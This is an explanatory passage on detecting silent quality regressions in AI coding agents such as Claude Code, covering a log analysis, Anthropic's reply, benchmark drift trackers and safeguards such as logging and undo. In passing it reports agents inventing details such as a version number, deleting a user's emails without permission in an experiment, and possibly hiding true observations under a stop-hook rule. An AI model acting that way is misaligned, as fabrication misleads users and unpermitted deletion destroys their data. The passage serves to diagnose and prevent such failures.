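Users can study the logs on their own machines, though they can't see a company's records. On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, complained in Claude Code's public bug list that the tool had become unusable for complex engineering. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, the complaint received more than 2,200 reactions within days. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* quotes her as saying that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

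Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik, who published it under his username as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1. Claude wrote the text from Vanik's data.

| Measure | January 30 – February 12 | March 8 – 23 |
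|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 21.0 |

These measures don't require knowing the right answer to each task. The changes are too large to be random noise, but the team also changed how it worked in the same weeks. It ran one to three sessions at a time in February, and five to ten or more across ten projects by early March. Its requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. Different projects may need different amounts of reading, and an agent that leaves the reading to a second agent could appear to edit without preparation.

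The early period also has little data. The published percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first column and 14,900 in the second, and Vanik had lost the January logs that held most of his earlier work.

The most widely repeated figure is the weakest. It comes from a stop hook, a script Vanik wrote to search Claude's final messages for phrases such as "should I continue" and make it keep working. The script acted 173 times in the 17 days from March 8, compared with zero times before. But he added each phrase after seeing Claude use it, and he apparently did not have the script in the earlier period, in which case the zero doesn't measure how often Claude used such phrases then.

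#### Anthropic's reply

Vanik's analysis linked the decline to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that the change affected only the display. Vanik's own estimates fit that reply. He inferred the length of hidden reasoning from a signature stored with each block. The median was about 560 characters at the beginning of March, when nearly all reasoning was visible, and about 600 after March 12, when all of it was hidden.

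Cherny named two other changes that could have shortened the reasoning. From February 9, the new Opus 4.6 set its own reasoning length (adaptive thinking), and in early March the default effort fell to medium. The timing of adaptive thinking better matches the start of the decline. The number of files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the next week, more than two weeks before the earliest of the three changes that Anthropic later confirmed. Those three changes can't explain most of the fall, and the team's expansion may account for some of it.

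Other users then sent in feedback numbers, and Cherny read five of their sessions. Every request had used high effort, so the lower default had not caused the errors. Claude had not reasoned at all on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested a setting that turns it off. Five sessions are too few to establish a cause, and Anthropic's account of April 23 doesn't include adaptive thinking among the three changes.

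Reports that engineers can match to server records seem more useful than general complaints. Anthropic says it was able to identify and fix the faults because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. Claude Code deletes session logs after a few weeks by default, so users who want to compare their own sessions over time need to save copies.

### Daily benchmark trackers

Independent trackers avoid the problem of changing work by giving an agent the same kind of tasks every day. MarginLab, for example, runs Claude Code on SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software tasks. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists how far the pass rate must change before MarginLab considers the change statistically significant.

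| Period | Tasks | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 13.8 points |
| One week | 350 | 4.8 points |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 points |

The daily figure matches the usual 95% margin of error for a pass rate of 55%, since 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 50) = 0.138. For the longer periods, the same formula gives margins of 5.2 and 2.6 points, slightly larger than the reported ones.

In January 2026, the tracker showed a significant drop of about 4% over a month, according to qwesr123 in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*. A drop of that size is detectable in four weeks of data but not in one week. The tracker can easily miss shorter faults. The 25-word limit in Claude Code lasted four days, long enough for about 200 tasks at MarginLab's rate. The margin of error for 200 tasks is about 7 points, more than twice the 3% drop that Anthropic measured.

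Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots each day's pass rate with a 90% confidence interval. Even if neither agent changed, about nine or ten of each agent's 95 intervals would miss the true rate by chance.

AI Stupid Level (2026) reduces this problem by looking for declines that last. It uses the Page-Hinkley test, which adds up how far each day's score falls below the previous average, minus a small allowance. Suppose the average is 90, the allowance is 1 point and an alarm goes off when the total exceeds 10. If the score drops to 87 and stays there, each day adds about 2 points and the alarm goes off on the sixth day. A single day at 85 adds 4 points, which later days at 90 gradually cancel. On November 13, 2026, after 50 to 52 days of results, the site reported no sustained decline for Claude Opus 5 in coding, reasoning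 or tool use.

A tracker can detect only faults that occur in its own setup. One that starts a new session for every task would have missed the idle-session bug, however many tasks it ran. One that calls the model directly through Anthropic's API would have missed all three Claude Code changes of 2026, because they did not affect the API.

### Making silent failures visible

Developers of agent programs can make failures much easier to detect later by recording the conditions of every run. A useful record includes the versions of the model and the program, the feature flags, the effort setting, the operating system and shell, the memory limit, the age of the session and the number of compactions. Cherny could rule out the lower effort default in five sessions because Anthropic had recorded the setting for each request. Fitch found the library-path bug by comparing an environment variable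 inside and outside Codex. Environment variables can contain passwords, so a program should record only those it needs, or only whether a value has changed.

Warnings at startup can alert users to some changes before any work begins. Anthropic has added one to Claude Code for users whose normal login has ended and whose work continues under another login that bills their organization. Without the warning, users might not notice the change until the bill arrived.

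During a run, the program can check that each command had its intended effect, which would have prevented the loss of files in Gemini CLI. *The studio* describes an automated agent that failed silently for six days because its program sent some models a reasoning setting they did not accept. The repair took two lines. One ended the outage by selecting a valid setting for each model. The other checked the step that writes the output and raised an alarm if it failed, which should expose the next outage, whatever its cause. This is one person's account and does not measure how often such checks help.

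Checks on an agent's words are less reliable than checks on files. Vanik's stop hook rejects any final message that contains "existing bug", even if the bug existed before the agent started. An agent under this rule may hide a true observation or change code it should have left alone.

Agents need a way to undo destructive steps. Instead of deleting and re-creating a file, Codex could write the new version under a temporary name and then replace the old file in a single step. If something interrupted the work, the old file would still be there. *Claude Code* describes the tool's `/rewind` command, which removes later turns and returns a session to an earlier checkpoint. A checkpoint on the user's machine can't recall an email or restore a remote database, so such actions need a backup or a person's approval first.

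The best measured benefit comes from the compaction experiment by Wang and colleagues, where repeating the instruction after compaction more than halved the number of sessions in which the agent deleted emails without permission. In the sessions where it still deleted emails, the user could have recovered them if the program had moved them to a trash folder instead of erasing them.
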